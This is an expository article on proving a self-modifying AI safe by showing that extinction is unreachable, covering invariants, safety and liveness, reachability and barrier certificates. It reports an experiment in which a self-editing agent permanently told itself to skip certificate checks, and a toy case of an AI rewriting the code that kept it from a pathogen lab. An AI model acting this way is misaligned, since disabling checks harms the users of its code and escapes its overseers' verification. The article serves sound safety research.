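# Proving self-modifying AI safe by showing that human extinction is unreachable

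## States, futures and what a safety proof claims

A formal safety proof for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a mathematical argument that the system cannot cause certain outcomes. The most ambitious version is a proof that a self-modifying AI, one that changes its own program, cannot cause human extinction. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers state precisely what a system must do and then prove that it does it.

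Formal methods have worked on real software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that was mathematically checked against a formal specification, giving a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most capable AI systems will behave. Much of the difficulty lies in those assumptions, and a small example can show what they are.

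### The vocabulary, in a fish tank

A home aquarium, for example, might have an electric heater and a controller. Once an hour, the controller reads the water temperature and runs a one-line program that turns the heater on below 25 degrees and off otherwise. Over the next hour, the water warms by one or two degrees if the heater is on, depending on the room, and stays the same or cools by one degree if it is off. Water at 31 degrees or more injures the fish, and they die three hours later even if the tank cools at once.

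A *state* is a full description of this small world at one moment: the temperature, the condition of the fish and the program in the controller. A *step* leads from one state to the next and here takes one hour. Since the room may be warm or cool, a state can have more than one possible next state. A *history* is a sequence of states joined by steps, and the *reachable set* contains every state that a history from the start can lead to.

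Suppose the tank starts at 24 degrees with healthy fish. The heater is on, so the next reading is 25 or 26. From either of those, the temperature stays the same or drops by one degree. The reachable temperatures are therefore 24, 25 and 26, however long the tank runs.

The *unsafe set* consists of the states that the proof must exclude. It includes the states with dead fish, from which the tank never returns to a state with live fish. An *absorbing state* is one that a system never leaves. The tank can still move between dead-fish states as the water warms and cools, so these states are absorbing only as a group. Human extinction counts as absorbing in the same way. The unsafe set should also include states in which the fish are still swimming but have been in water of 31 degrees. These are *states of no return*, in which the fish are alive but no available action would save them.

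The unsafe set should include the doomed as well as the dead because a guarantee may have a limited *horizon*, the length of time or number of steps it covers. Suppose the owner has set the switch-off point to 40 degrees by mistake. The water can now reach 32 degrees after four hours, and the first fish can die after seven. A proof that no fish is dead within six hours would be valid for this tank, although in some histories the fish have been past saving for two of those hours. A guarantee with a finite horizon is of little use if the unsafe set omits states of no return, because the system can meet it even after the bad outcome has become unavoidable. With an unlimited horizon this problem disappears, because every doomed fish eventually dies.

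### When the program can rewrite itself

So far the program has been a fixed part of the state. If the controller can choose its own switch-off point, a step can change both the water and the rule that produces later steps. Two tanks with healthy fish at 24 degrees are then in different states if one controller switches off at 25 degrees and the other at 40, and their futures differ too.

The proof can still hold despite this. If the controller can pick a new switch-off point every hour, anywhere from 20 to 28 degrees, the water still stays between 19 and 29. But if the controller can also rewrite the line of code that imposes the limit of 28, two rewrites are enough to set the switch-off point to 40, and a state in which the fish are dead becomes reachable. The proof therefore depends on which rewrites count as permitted steps, and on whether the restriction on rewrites can itself be rewritten.

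*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models self-modification formally by giving each action two components, aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁). The first, ǎₜ, acts on the environment, and the second, πₜ₊₁, is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself selects πₜ₊₁ = πₜ. If only one policy is available, the model reduces to that of an ordinary agent, so the usual theory of fixed programs is a special case.

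Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, went further and described a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved the rewrite useful. The machine's state s is a string of bits, and its program p is a stretch of that same string. The hardware obeys a fixed law,

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)),

where Env is the state of the environment. A rewrite can replace the whole of p, including the part that searches for proofs, yet it never touches F. This arrangement leaves something constant to reason about: the program changes, but it changes according to a rule that does not. (An AI able to redesign its own hardware would need a wider model, with the hardware inside the state and the laws of physics, or some approximation to them, in the role of F.) The theorems that the Gödel machine looks for concern usefulness, measured by a utility function, and not anybody's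 safety. What carries over is the treatment of code as one more part of the state.

Current AI development contains self-modification in a looser form, without the proofs. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey systems that make lasting changes to their own models, prompts, memories, tools and workflows. They illustrate the depth of such changes with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent may add a standing instruction to run the tests. It may instead change the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, or, going deeper still, change the procedure by which it revises such rules. For this deepest kind of change Pu and colleagues write

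(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁),

where h is the learned policy, B the set of choices that govern how the system learns, F the feedback on its performance (unrelated to Schmidhuber's F), and U the mechanism that revises B. U appears on both sides of the equation: the update mechanism is among the things it updates.

They report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which such a change persisted. It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. After training on tasks that contained self-signed security certificates, the editing agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further development on clean ones. A proof about the original version would not have covered this behavior unless it had included the edits among the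 possible steps. Pu and colleagues therefore warn that changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results.

### The guarantee as a conditional

Write I for the set of starting states, M for the world model (the mathematical description of how the AI's actions and other events change the state) and U, from here on, for the unsafe set. The theorem that a safety proof aims at is then

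Reach(I, M) ∩ U = ∅.

In words, no state reachable from I by the steps in M is unsafe. This is a statement about mathematical objects, and a claim about real people requires further premises. If the start, the world model and the specification are right, then no state that the system can actually reach is unsafe. The *specification* is the formal statement of which states or histories are acceptable. In the simplest case, it consists of the unsafe set alone.

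Each premise can fail while the others hold:

1. The system really starts in one of the states in I. This fails if the water is already at 31 degrees when the owner plugs the controller in. As the program is part of the state, it also fails if the factory installed a different program from the one in the proof.
2. The world model includes every step that can occur. This fails if afternoon sun warms the tank while the heater is off.
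3. The specification excludes everything that people want excluded. This fails if the unsafe set covers heat but omits ammonia, which also kills fish. For human beings the corresponding task, a formal definition of extinction and of the point past which it is unavoidable, is considerably harder.
4. The proof is valid. This fails if the software that checks it has a bug and accepts a bad argument.

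If a premise is false, the theorem still holds but no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since the fish may well survive a sunny afternoon. Some mistakes in the world model are more dangerous than others. Adding steps that could never happen can only enlarge the reachable set, so at worst a safe system fails to get its proof. Leaving out real steps is more dangerous because it shrinks the reachable set and makes the theorem easier to prove, so an easy proof is no evidence that the model is good. For example, in a model where heaters produce no heat, no controller setting is dangerous.

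Engineers stated such assumptions openly before the present interest in AI. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the traditional task is to show that M, the model being verified, satisfies a property P, and engineers often add a description E of the environment to make their assumptions about it explicit. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, likewise start from three separate inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. They point out that in most traditional applications the system is precisely known, such as a program written in C, whereas a system that learns keeps changing. Verification must then either account for future changes in advance or be repeated as they occur. Treating the code as part of the state is an attempt to account for them in advance.

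### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known plan for building AI around such a conditional is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024). It groups several research programmes under the name guaranteed safe AI and gives them a common architecture with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The intended guarantees are quantitative, so a bound on the probability of harm would qualify, as would a proof that harm is unreachable.

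A *proof certificate* is a written proof in a form that a simple procedure can check line by line. For the original fish tank, it could be a table with one row for each of the temperatures 24, 25 and 26, listing the two possible next temperatures. The checker confirms that the starting temperature is in the table, that each of the six transitions follows the rules and leads to a temperature in the table, and that no row is unsafe. The check does not depend on how the table was found. People could therefore accept a proof from a source they do not trust, perhaps the AI itself, provided that they trust the checker. This is useful because checking a proof is routine work even when finding it may take great ingenuity.

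As Seshia and colleagues describe the usual procedure, a verification tool returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a history that ends in a violation. For the tank with the switch-off point at 40, the sequence 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 would be a counterexample. Only some tools back up a yes with a proof. In machine learning, "verifier" can be used more loosely for a program that assesses whether an attempt succeeded. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that one saved verifier of this sort, in a system called SEAR, was wrong on 91% of the later trial runs that it passed. A proof certificate is supposed to replace this kind of fallible judgement about an outcome.

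The certificate holds only relative to the world model, so it covers premise 4 but not the other three. This is often good enough for ordinary software because, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* observes, its correctness is defined relative to a fixed and known model of the machine. But AI systems, especially robots, operate in environments that their designers know only in part, and researchers disagree about whether any model of those environments could be complete enough to support a guarantee about extinction. As a partial remedy, Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying the assumptions about the environment that the proof needs and having the system monitor them while it runs. This helps when a broken assumption leaves time to react, as when the owner notices the sun on the glass at 27 degrees and can still draw the curtains, rather than at 31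 degrees, when it is too late.

### Proof, testing and the missing second trial

Each test runs the system and observes a single history, while a proof covers every history in the model, including those nobody thought to try. But a test in the real world can expose a mistake in the model, as when the owner finds the water at 29 degrees on a bright day. Further deduction from a model without sunshine could not have revealed that. Engineers of ordinary machines use both methods and correct the model when a test contradicts it.

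This cycle breaks down with extinction, because nobody would be left to read the result of a test that ended in it. Any record of past trials that people can consult therefore contains no extinctions. Clean records are weak evidence in any case. If a system has passed n independent trials without failure, its chance of failure per trial may still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a thousand clean trials are consistent with a risk of up to about 0.3% per trial. Self-modification makes the evidence weaker still, because the count applies only to the version tested and in principle restarts at zero with every rewrite.

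Proof is therefore appealing because it could settle whether a system is safe before the system runs. Developers can often undo a bad software update by restoring the previous version, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that such a rollback restores only the computational state, and concludes that limits on trials must be in force before a change is admitted. In the aquarium example, reinstalling the old program restores the switch-off point of 25 degrees but does not undo any harm to the fish. For the same reason, a safety proof for a self-modifying AI has to cover a rewrite before it takes effect.

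## Deriving a safe outcome versus excluding unsafe ones

A proof that extinction is unreachable does not show that anything good will happen. Below, *exclusion* means a proof that no unsafe state ever occurs, and *derivation* means a more ambitious proof that a good outcome will occur.

Let G be the good set, the states that count as a safe outcome, and let U be the unsafe set as before. The letter h stands for any history that begins in I and follows the steps of the world model M, and hₙ is its state after n steps. The two claims are

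derivation: for every h there is an n such that hₘ ∈ G for all m ≥ n;

exclusion: for every h and every n, hₙ ∉ U.

Under derivation, every history eventually enters the good set and stays there, though some may take much longer than others. Under exclusion, no history ever enters U, which restates the earlier theorem Reach(I, M) ∩ U = ∅ in terms of individual histories. The histories are infinite, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a halted process as repeating its last state forever.

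### Safety and liveness

The distinction comes from the study of ordinary programs. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a way to prove that a program gives a correct answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls having to generalize both ideas because he was writing algorithms in which several processes run at once, and few of these were supposed to stop. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) therefore distinguished *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, from *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen.

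A safety property in this sense rules out some event, whether or not the event is dangerous. For example, "The heater never runs on a Tuesday" is a safety property of the fish tank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes in a footnote that it uses "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behavior, so its "safety specification" may include things that must happen.

Alpern and Schneider made the definitions exact. A property P is a set of histories. It is a safety property if every history outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has a continuation in P. Exclusion is therefore a safety claim, because once a history enters U at step n, no later step can undo the violation. Derivation is a liveness claim, because any finite beginning can continue with an endless run of good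 states. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) accordingly classifies "from some point on, always p" as liveness.

This holds even if the beginning contains extinction, because the definition considers every sequence of states, including those that no real system could produce, such as a thousand years of extinction followed by endless prosperity. In a particular world, however, a single step can make the good outcome impossible. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example of a number x that starts at 1 and can change only by being multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness requirement is that x is odd infinitely often. The rules permit multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, which makes x permanently even, so the requirement can no longer be met. Lamport calls a safety property and a liveness property *machine closed* if every finite beginning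 that obeys the safety property has a continuation that satisfies both. In a world whose rules permit extinction, those rules and the requirement of a good future are not machine closed.

The two claims also differ in what a finite record of observations can show. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes liveness properties as those that no finite beginning can definitively refute, and uses *morbidity* for properties that could still be violated after any finite beginning. "Eventually good for ever" fits both descriptions, so a finite record can neither refute nor confirm it without a model of the system that produced the record. A finite record can refute "never unsafe" but cannot confirm it.

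Alpern and Schneider's best-known result is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of P together with every history outside P̄. A history in both P̄ and L must be in P, so P̄ ∩ L = P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in P̄ but outside P. Deleting them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because P̄ is the smallest.

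*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) works this out for a process that performs some number of 0-actions and then only 1-actions. The safety part forbids a 0 after a 1. For infinite histories, the liveness part requires that a 1 eventually occurs. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends the theorem to properties that hold to a degree. The value of a history is then the lower of two values, one from a safety property and one from a liveness property.

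Any specification for an AI consists of something to exclude (the safety part) and something to bring about (the liveness part), although either part may be trivial. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants to shear her sheep at most once a year and to use the meat only at the end. Neither the safety part nor the liveness part of this requirement ensures the other, which sometimes causes problems for people who test them separately.

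### Invariants and ranking functions

To prove exclusion, it is enough to find an *invariant*, a set J of states that meets three conditions:

1. J contains every starting state.
2. No step leads from a state inside J to a state outside it.
3. J contains no unsafe state.

The history starts inside J and no step takes it out, so by induction it never reaches U. The table of temperatures for the fish tank was such an invariant. For systems that change continuously, a condition on rates of change replaces the condition on steps. If exclusion is true, an invariant exists, since the reachable set itself meets all three conditions. The difficulty is finding one that somebody can write down and check.

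Lamport's 1977 paper shows how much work an invariant can save. In his "bakery" algorithm, several processes take numbers and wait their turn to run code that only one of them may run at a time. The numbers can grow without limit, so nobody can check every state, and Lamport judged an exhaustive analysis of cases impractical. He instead attached a condition to each point in the program and showed that every step preserved these conditions. He also had to check that a step by one process could not make another process's condition false, but only 11 of the 418 possible combinations needed a proof. The checking was routine, but choosing the conditions took, in his words, "considerable human ingenuity".

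Invariants also work on systems much cleverer than the person who writes the proof. Kornai, who argues that guarantees about artificial general intelligence have to be mathematical, imagines an AI whose goal is to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. The AI will fail whatever its utility function is and however it rewrites its own code. The classical proof of impossibility fits the invariant rule. If the circle has radius 1, each permitted construction keeps all lengths within a certain set of numbers, and the length required, √π, lies outside that set. However, the proof covers only those two tools. An AI that can also roll the circle along the ruler can obtain a length equal to the circumference and easily construct the square from it.

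Derivation also needs a *ranking function*, a rule V that assigns each state a non-negative whole number such that every step from a state outside G lowers the number. If, in addition, no step leaves G, every history must enter G and stay there, because a non-negative whole number cannot keep falling forever. If V is 5 at the start, the history is in G after at most five steps. More general versions replace the whole numbers with any ordered set that has no infinite descending sequence.

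In their 1987 paper, Alpern and Schneider proved that an invariant argument suffices for safety properties, while liveness properties also require a ranking function (which they call a variant function). Their proof covers properties specified by deterministic Büchi automata, simple machines that read an infinite history and accept it if they pass through designated states infinitely often. Liveness still requires the invariant because the prover must know which states the system can be in before showing that each step from them makes progress.

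### A model with six states

Consider an AI whose world has six possible states.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI starts up | B, C |
| B | It works on its task | D |
| C | It revises its own code | C |
| D | It has finished, and people are well | D |
| E | It controls a laboratory that can make deadly pathogens | X |
| X | Humanity is extinct | X |

Here A is the starting state, D is the only good state and X is extinction. The set {A, B, C, D} contains A but not X. All five steps that begin in the set (A to B, A to C, B to D, C to C and D to D) also end in it, so the set is an invariant and X is unreachable. There is a step from E to X, but no history from A reaches E.

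The larger set {A, B, C, D, E}, which contains every state with living people, fails the second condition because the step from E to X leaves it, even though the AI never takes that step. A true statement such as "people are still alive" often has to be strengthened, so that fewer states satisfy it, before it can serve as an invariant. In Lamport's retrospective, an *inductive invariant* is one that remains true after every step from every state satisfying it, even states that the program can never reach.

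Derivation fails in this model because the AI can follow the history A, C, C, C and so on, revising its code forever without reaching D. No ranking function exists either, since the step from C to C would require V(C) to be smaller than itself. If the AI could not go from A to C, then V(A) = 2, V(B) = 1 and V(D) = 0 would prove that it reaches D within two steps.

Suppose the modeler overlooked a step from C to E, such as a revision that deletes the code keeping the AI away from the laboratory. The set {A, B, C, D} is then no longer an invariant, and no other set can replace it, because any invariant must contain A and therefore C, E and X. The history A, C, E, X takes only three steps. The original proof is still valid for the model without the step from C to E.

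An overlooked step from C to D would not have affected the exclusion proof, because it stays inside the invariant. It would have made D possible from C but not guaranteed, since the AI could still choose C every time. Guaranteeing D would require a *fairness* assumption, for instance that the AI eventually takes any step that stays continuously available to it. Lamport observed in 1977 that histories in which some process never moves do not affect safety properties but must be ruled out to prove liveness. Such assumptions are reasonable for a computer whose scheduler gives every program a turn. It is less clear what would justify them for an AI that can choose to keep revising its code, or for a committee that can always postpone a decision until its next meeting.

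### When derivation implies exclusion

Suppose that no state is both good and extinct, and that no step leads out of the good states or out of the extinct states. Then a successful derivation also excludes extinction. If a history reached an extinct state at step n, its state would be extinct at every later step. But the derivation shows that the same history is in a good state from some step onwards, so at any late enough step its state would be both good and extinct, which is impossible.

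The reverse does not hold, since the original six-state model excludes X without guaranteeing D. The two claims coincide if every history must end up either in G or in extinction, because excluding extinction then leaves only G. They also coincide if G contains every state in which people are alive. As nobody returns from extinction, people who are alive from some point on must have been alive throughout. This way of closing the gap does so by counting C, and every other condition short of extinction, as a good outcome. (If extinction is reachable, the claims agree for an uninteresting reason: both are false.)

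Deriving a safe outcome rules out a bad state only if that state is permanent or inevitably leads to one that is. A proof that every history ends in permanent peace does not exclude a terrible war along the way. It does exclude extinction, because extinction is permanent, and any state that makes extinction inevitable.

The premise that humans are not extinct in any good state can fail if G is worded carelessly. For example, if G is "no human being is ill", it includes every state in which there are no human beings, so an AI could satisfy the derivation by killing everyone.

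### What each proof requires

A derivation needs a definition of a good outcome. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* arranges possible specifications on a scale from Level 0, which has no specification, to Level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. The outcome could be modest, such as everyone being alive and the AI permanently switched off, so a derivation does not have to start from Level 7. But the more people want from the outcome, the more of it they must define. Substitutes that are easier to measure may track the real aim in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for them.

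Deriving a safe outcome also requires a proof of progress, and the rest of the world can block progress without doing any harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to model people by a set of possible behaviors and to verify the specification for every behavior in the set, which avoids predicting what each person will do. If that set includes people who put off a necessary decision forever, any derivation that depends on their decision fails, but a proof that excludes unsafe outcomes can still hold.

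Exclusion requires a complete description of the bad outcomes, though not a definition of the good ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a safety specification in this form, as the states of the world that people consider unacceptable. An exclusion proof gives no protection against a catastrophe missing from U, whereas a derivation rules out every lasting catastrophe outside G, including those that nobody thought of. An overlooked step into disaster invalidates either kind of proof. An exclusion proof still holds if the overlooked steps stay inside its invariant, but a derivation can fail because of a harmless detour that never ends.

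Excluding more than necessary can reduce the risk from an incomplete list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses requirements that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. A requirement this strict would protect against many harms that its author had not listed, but it would also rule out much of what people want an AI for.

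The extreme case is a system that does nothing. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm trivially keeps two processes from running a critical piece of code at the same time if neither process ever runs it. An AI that never acts likewise cannot cause extinction, but it might still fail an exclusion proof, depending on U. If U contains extinction from any cause, an idle AI satisfies the specification only in a model where nothing else, such as an asteroid, can cause extinction. If U contains only extinctions that the AI causes, somebody has to define causation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions both harm and causation among the terms that are hard to formalize.

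An exclusion proof can require the AI to be useful if the requirement has a deadline. Lamport notes that although "the program eventually stops" is a liveness property, "the program stops within a billion years" is a safety property, because the first billion years are enough to show whether it is false. In the six-state model, one can add a step counter to the state and declare every state unsafe in which the counter has reached 2 and the AI is not in D. The history A, C, C then violates the specification at its second step. Any derivation with a known time limit can be rewritten as an exclusion in this way. This does not make the proof easier, because one still has to define the good outcome and show that the AI reaches it in time.

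### The word "final"

Unlike a program that stops, an AI that goes on acting and modifying itself has no final state that one could inspect as the outcome. In a derivation, the nearest thing to a final state is the moment after which the history never leaves G. But if the derivation shows only that this moment eventually comes, without a time limit, it is compatible with a wait of a billion years, and everyone now alive could die before the good outcome arrives.

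Exclusion goes wrong in a different way if "final" means "at time T". Because extinction is permanent, a proof that humanity is not extinct at time T also covers every earlier time, but not any later time. In the six-state model with the step from C to E, a valid proof can exclude extinction at step 2 even though the AI may be in E by then and humanity may be extinct one step later.

Adding states of no return to the unsafe set, as in the fish tank, helps only partly. The unsafe set then includes E, but after one step the AI is in B or C. Neither is a state of no return, since the AI can stay in C indefinitely, yet extinction is only two steps away from C. An invariant avoids this difficulty because its second condition applies to every step, so a single argument covers all times.

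No physical machine runs for ever, but Lamport defends infinite histories as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of whole numbers. Developers could instead prove safety for a finite period, such as ten years, and plan to prove it for another ten before that period ends. The first proof would not ensure that a second one exists. In the modified model, an AI guaranteed safe up to step 1 can end up in C, and from there no proof can rule out extinction over the next three steps.

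## How a set of futures can be bounded without predicting them

An exclusion proof needs an invariant, and the earlier examples were small enough to find one by inspection. *Reachability analysis* is a general procedure for computing one. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, write Post(Z) for the set of states that one step can lead to from a set Z. In that notation, the procedure is:

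1. Begin with the starting states, R₀ = I.
2. Compute the one-step image Post(R₀), which contains every possible next state.
3. Form the union R₁ = R₀ ∪ Post(R₀).
4. Repeat this with Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ Post(Rₖ) until a round adds nothing new. The set is then a *fixed point*.
5. Check whether the final set contains an unsafe state.

For the original fish tank, the set starts with only 24 degrees. The first round adds 25 and 26 degrees, and the second adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Nobody has to know whether the room will be warm or cool, because each round includes both possibilities.

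If a system has finitely many states, the procedure must stop, since every round before the last adds at least one state. With infinitely many states it may go on forever. Even then, k rounds without an unsafe state prove safety for k steps.

### Two systems with the same disturbance

Suppose x measures how far a system has drifted from its target. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1.5. At every step, a disturbance w pushes x by an unknown amount between −0.1 and 0.1.

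If the next value is x' = 0.9x + w, then |x| ≤ 1 implies |x'| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, and x never enters the unsafe set.

If instead x' = 1.1x + w, the bound on |x| grows to 1.2 after one step, 1.42 after two and 1.662 after three. The proof covers only two steps, and no proof can cover a third, because the history that starts at 1 and has w = 0.1 at every step reaches 1.662. Knowing the starting value more precisely helps little. Even if x starts at exactly 0, the disturbance can carry it past 1.5 in ten steps.

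Neither calculation predicts x or assigns probabilities to the disturbances. In the first system, uncertainty about the past shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the new disturbance can be added without exceeding the bound. In the second system, that uncertainty grows by a tenth at each step.

### Over-approximation and false alarms

Computing Post exactly is rarely practical for nonlinear systems with several variables. Verification tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set S of some simple shape that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If S contains no unsafe state, then no unsafe state is reachable, so the exclusion proof remains valid.

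One common technique replaces a curved function with two flat ones, a lower bound and an upper bound, and carries the whole region between them forward. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proves that its version of this technique always encloses the true states of a system controlled by a neural network.

Bounding the futures this way can cause false alarms. If S contains an unsafe state, the system may be unsafe, or S may be too large. For example, suppose a point starts somewhere in the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1, each step turns it by 45 degrees about the center, and the states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. The corners are √2, or about 1.41, from the center, and turning never changes that distance, so the point cannot reach an unsafe state. Now suppose a tool stores only upright boxes. After one step, the smallest upright box around the tilted square extends to 1.41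 in each direction. The tool then turns this whole box, including the corners outside the tilted square, so its next box extends to 2. The tool reports a possible violation, although the true set after two steps is the original square.

Tools can reduce such errors by cutting the set into smaller pieces and bounding each separately. Akinwande and colleagues use *branch and bound*, which keeps splitting only the unsettled cases until each yields a proof or a real counterexample. Choosing a better shape for the bound can also help. In the example, a disc of radius √2 contains the starting square and rotates onto itself, so it contains every future state.

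### Barrier certificates

The disc is an invariant described by a formula, x² + y² ≤ 2. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed searching directly for such formulas, which they called *barrier certificates*. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the conditions with three numbers γ ≤ δ < η. A function B that assigns a number to each state is a barrier certificate if:

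1. B ≤ γ at every starting state;
2. B ≥ η at every unsafe state;
3. whenever B ≤ δ at one state, B ≤ δ at every possible next state.

The states with B ≤ δ then form an invariant. For the turning point, B = x² + y² works with γ = δ = 2 and η = 2.25. For x' = 0.9x + w, B = |x| works with γ = δ = 1 and η = 1.5.

In continuous time, the third condition restricts the rate of change of B. A simple and strict version requires that B not increase anywhere. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) points out that any weighted average of two such certificates is also a certificate, which makes the search easier. However, the strict version can fail where a looser one succeeds. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) gives an example of a system with no certificate of the strict kind.

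Checking a barrier certificate does not require computing any histories. As with invariants in general, a certificate exists whenever the system is safe, according to a theorem that Alavi and colleagues state, but it may be hard to find.

### Every action safe, or some action safe

No one controls w. Now suppose that a controller sees x and then chooses an action a between −0.2 and 0.2, so that x' = 1.1x + a + w.

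If the controller may choose any permitted action, the system is unsafe. Starting from x = 1, choosing a = 0.2 with w = 0.1 gives 1.4, and repeating it gives 1.84. But if the controller pushes x toward the center when needed, it can keep 1.1x + a between −0.9 and 0.9 whenever |x| ≤ 1. The disturbance w then cannot take x outside [−1, 1].

Alavi and colleagues distinguish *robust safety*, in which every sequence of inputs keeps the system safe, from *safe controllability*, in which at least one sequence does. The states from which some way of acting keeps a system safe forever make up its *viability kernel*. If there are disturbances, that way of acting must work against all of them. In the example, the viability kernel is the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1.2 the system is still safe, but even with the best action at every step, the worst disturbances push x to 1.22, then 1.242, and past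 1.5 at the tenth step.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes such sets by treating control and disturbance as opponents in a game. It gives each state a value, roughly how close the system comes to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the *backward reachable tube* as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within time T under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. These are states of no return under worst-case disturbances, but the tube omits any from which failure takes longer than T. For example, the state 1.2 is outside the tube if T is nine steps and inside it if T is ten.

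An AI may not take a safe action even when one exists. If its rule for choosing actions is fixed, the model can include that rule, and the proof then has to cover every disturbance but only the one action the rule selects in each state. If the AI can rewrite the rule, the proof must also cover the actions that later rules might select.

### Bounding a chaotic system

The Lorenz system, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, shows how far exclusion can go without prediction. With the usual parameters, its three variables obey

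dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system is chaotic. A small difference between two starting points grows on average by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so an error of one millionth reaches the size of the motion after roughly 18 units. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 2.5 units.

A bound on the motion nevertheless takes a few lines of algebra. Let D be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38), so that D = x² + y² + (z − 38)². Substituting the equations into the derivative of D makes the xyz and xy terms cancel, leaving

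dD/dt = −2[10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² − (8/3)·19²].

The distance can increase only inside an ellipsoid centered on (0, 0, 19), where the bracket is negative. A ball of radius 39.25 around (0, 0, 38) contains this ellipsoid, so the distance never increases on the ball's surface or outside it, and a path that starts inside the ball never leaves it. *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems* (2017) gives the general formula for the radius. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) finds the same 39.25 by numerical optimization, while an older theorem gives 101.33.

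A path that starts inside the ball therefore never reaches x = 40, although nobody can practically forecast whether x will be positive at time 100. The proof works because the equations pull distant points inward and every point with x = 40 lies outside the ball. The proof would not help if the unsafe set began at x = 10, because typical paths pass that value repeatedly. Chaos alone does not rule out an exclusion proof, but the proof needs some feature of the system that confines its paths.

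### Aircraft and neural-network controllers

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the best-studied applications of these methods. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) dates the first onboard system to the 1970s. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied its planned successor, ACAS X, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They determined the positions in which the advice to pilots is safe, under a precise set of assumptions. The conference version also discusses cases in which the real system's advice at the time conflicted with the safety theorem.

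ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers therefore proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks that needed about 3 megabytes. Researchers then verified many properties of the networks alone, for example that a network advises a turn when another aircraft approaches head-on. Proving such a property does not show that the turn prevents a collision.

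*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. It assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder flying straight. The method starts from all states in which the aircraft are dangerously close and works backward one second at a time to find any path from a state beyond the system's operating range. To make the search manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and divided the unsafe set into about 1.27 million pieces.

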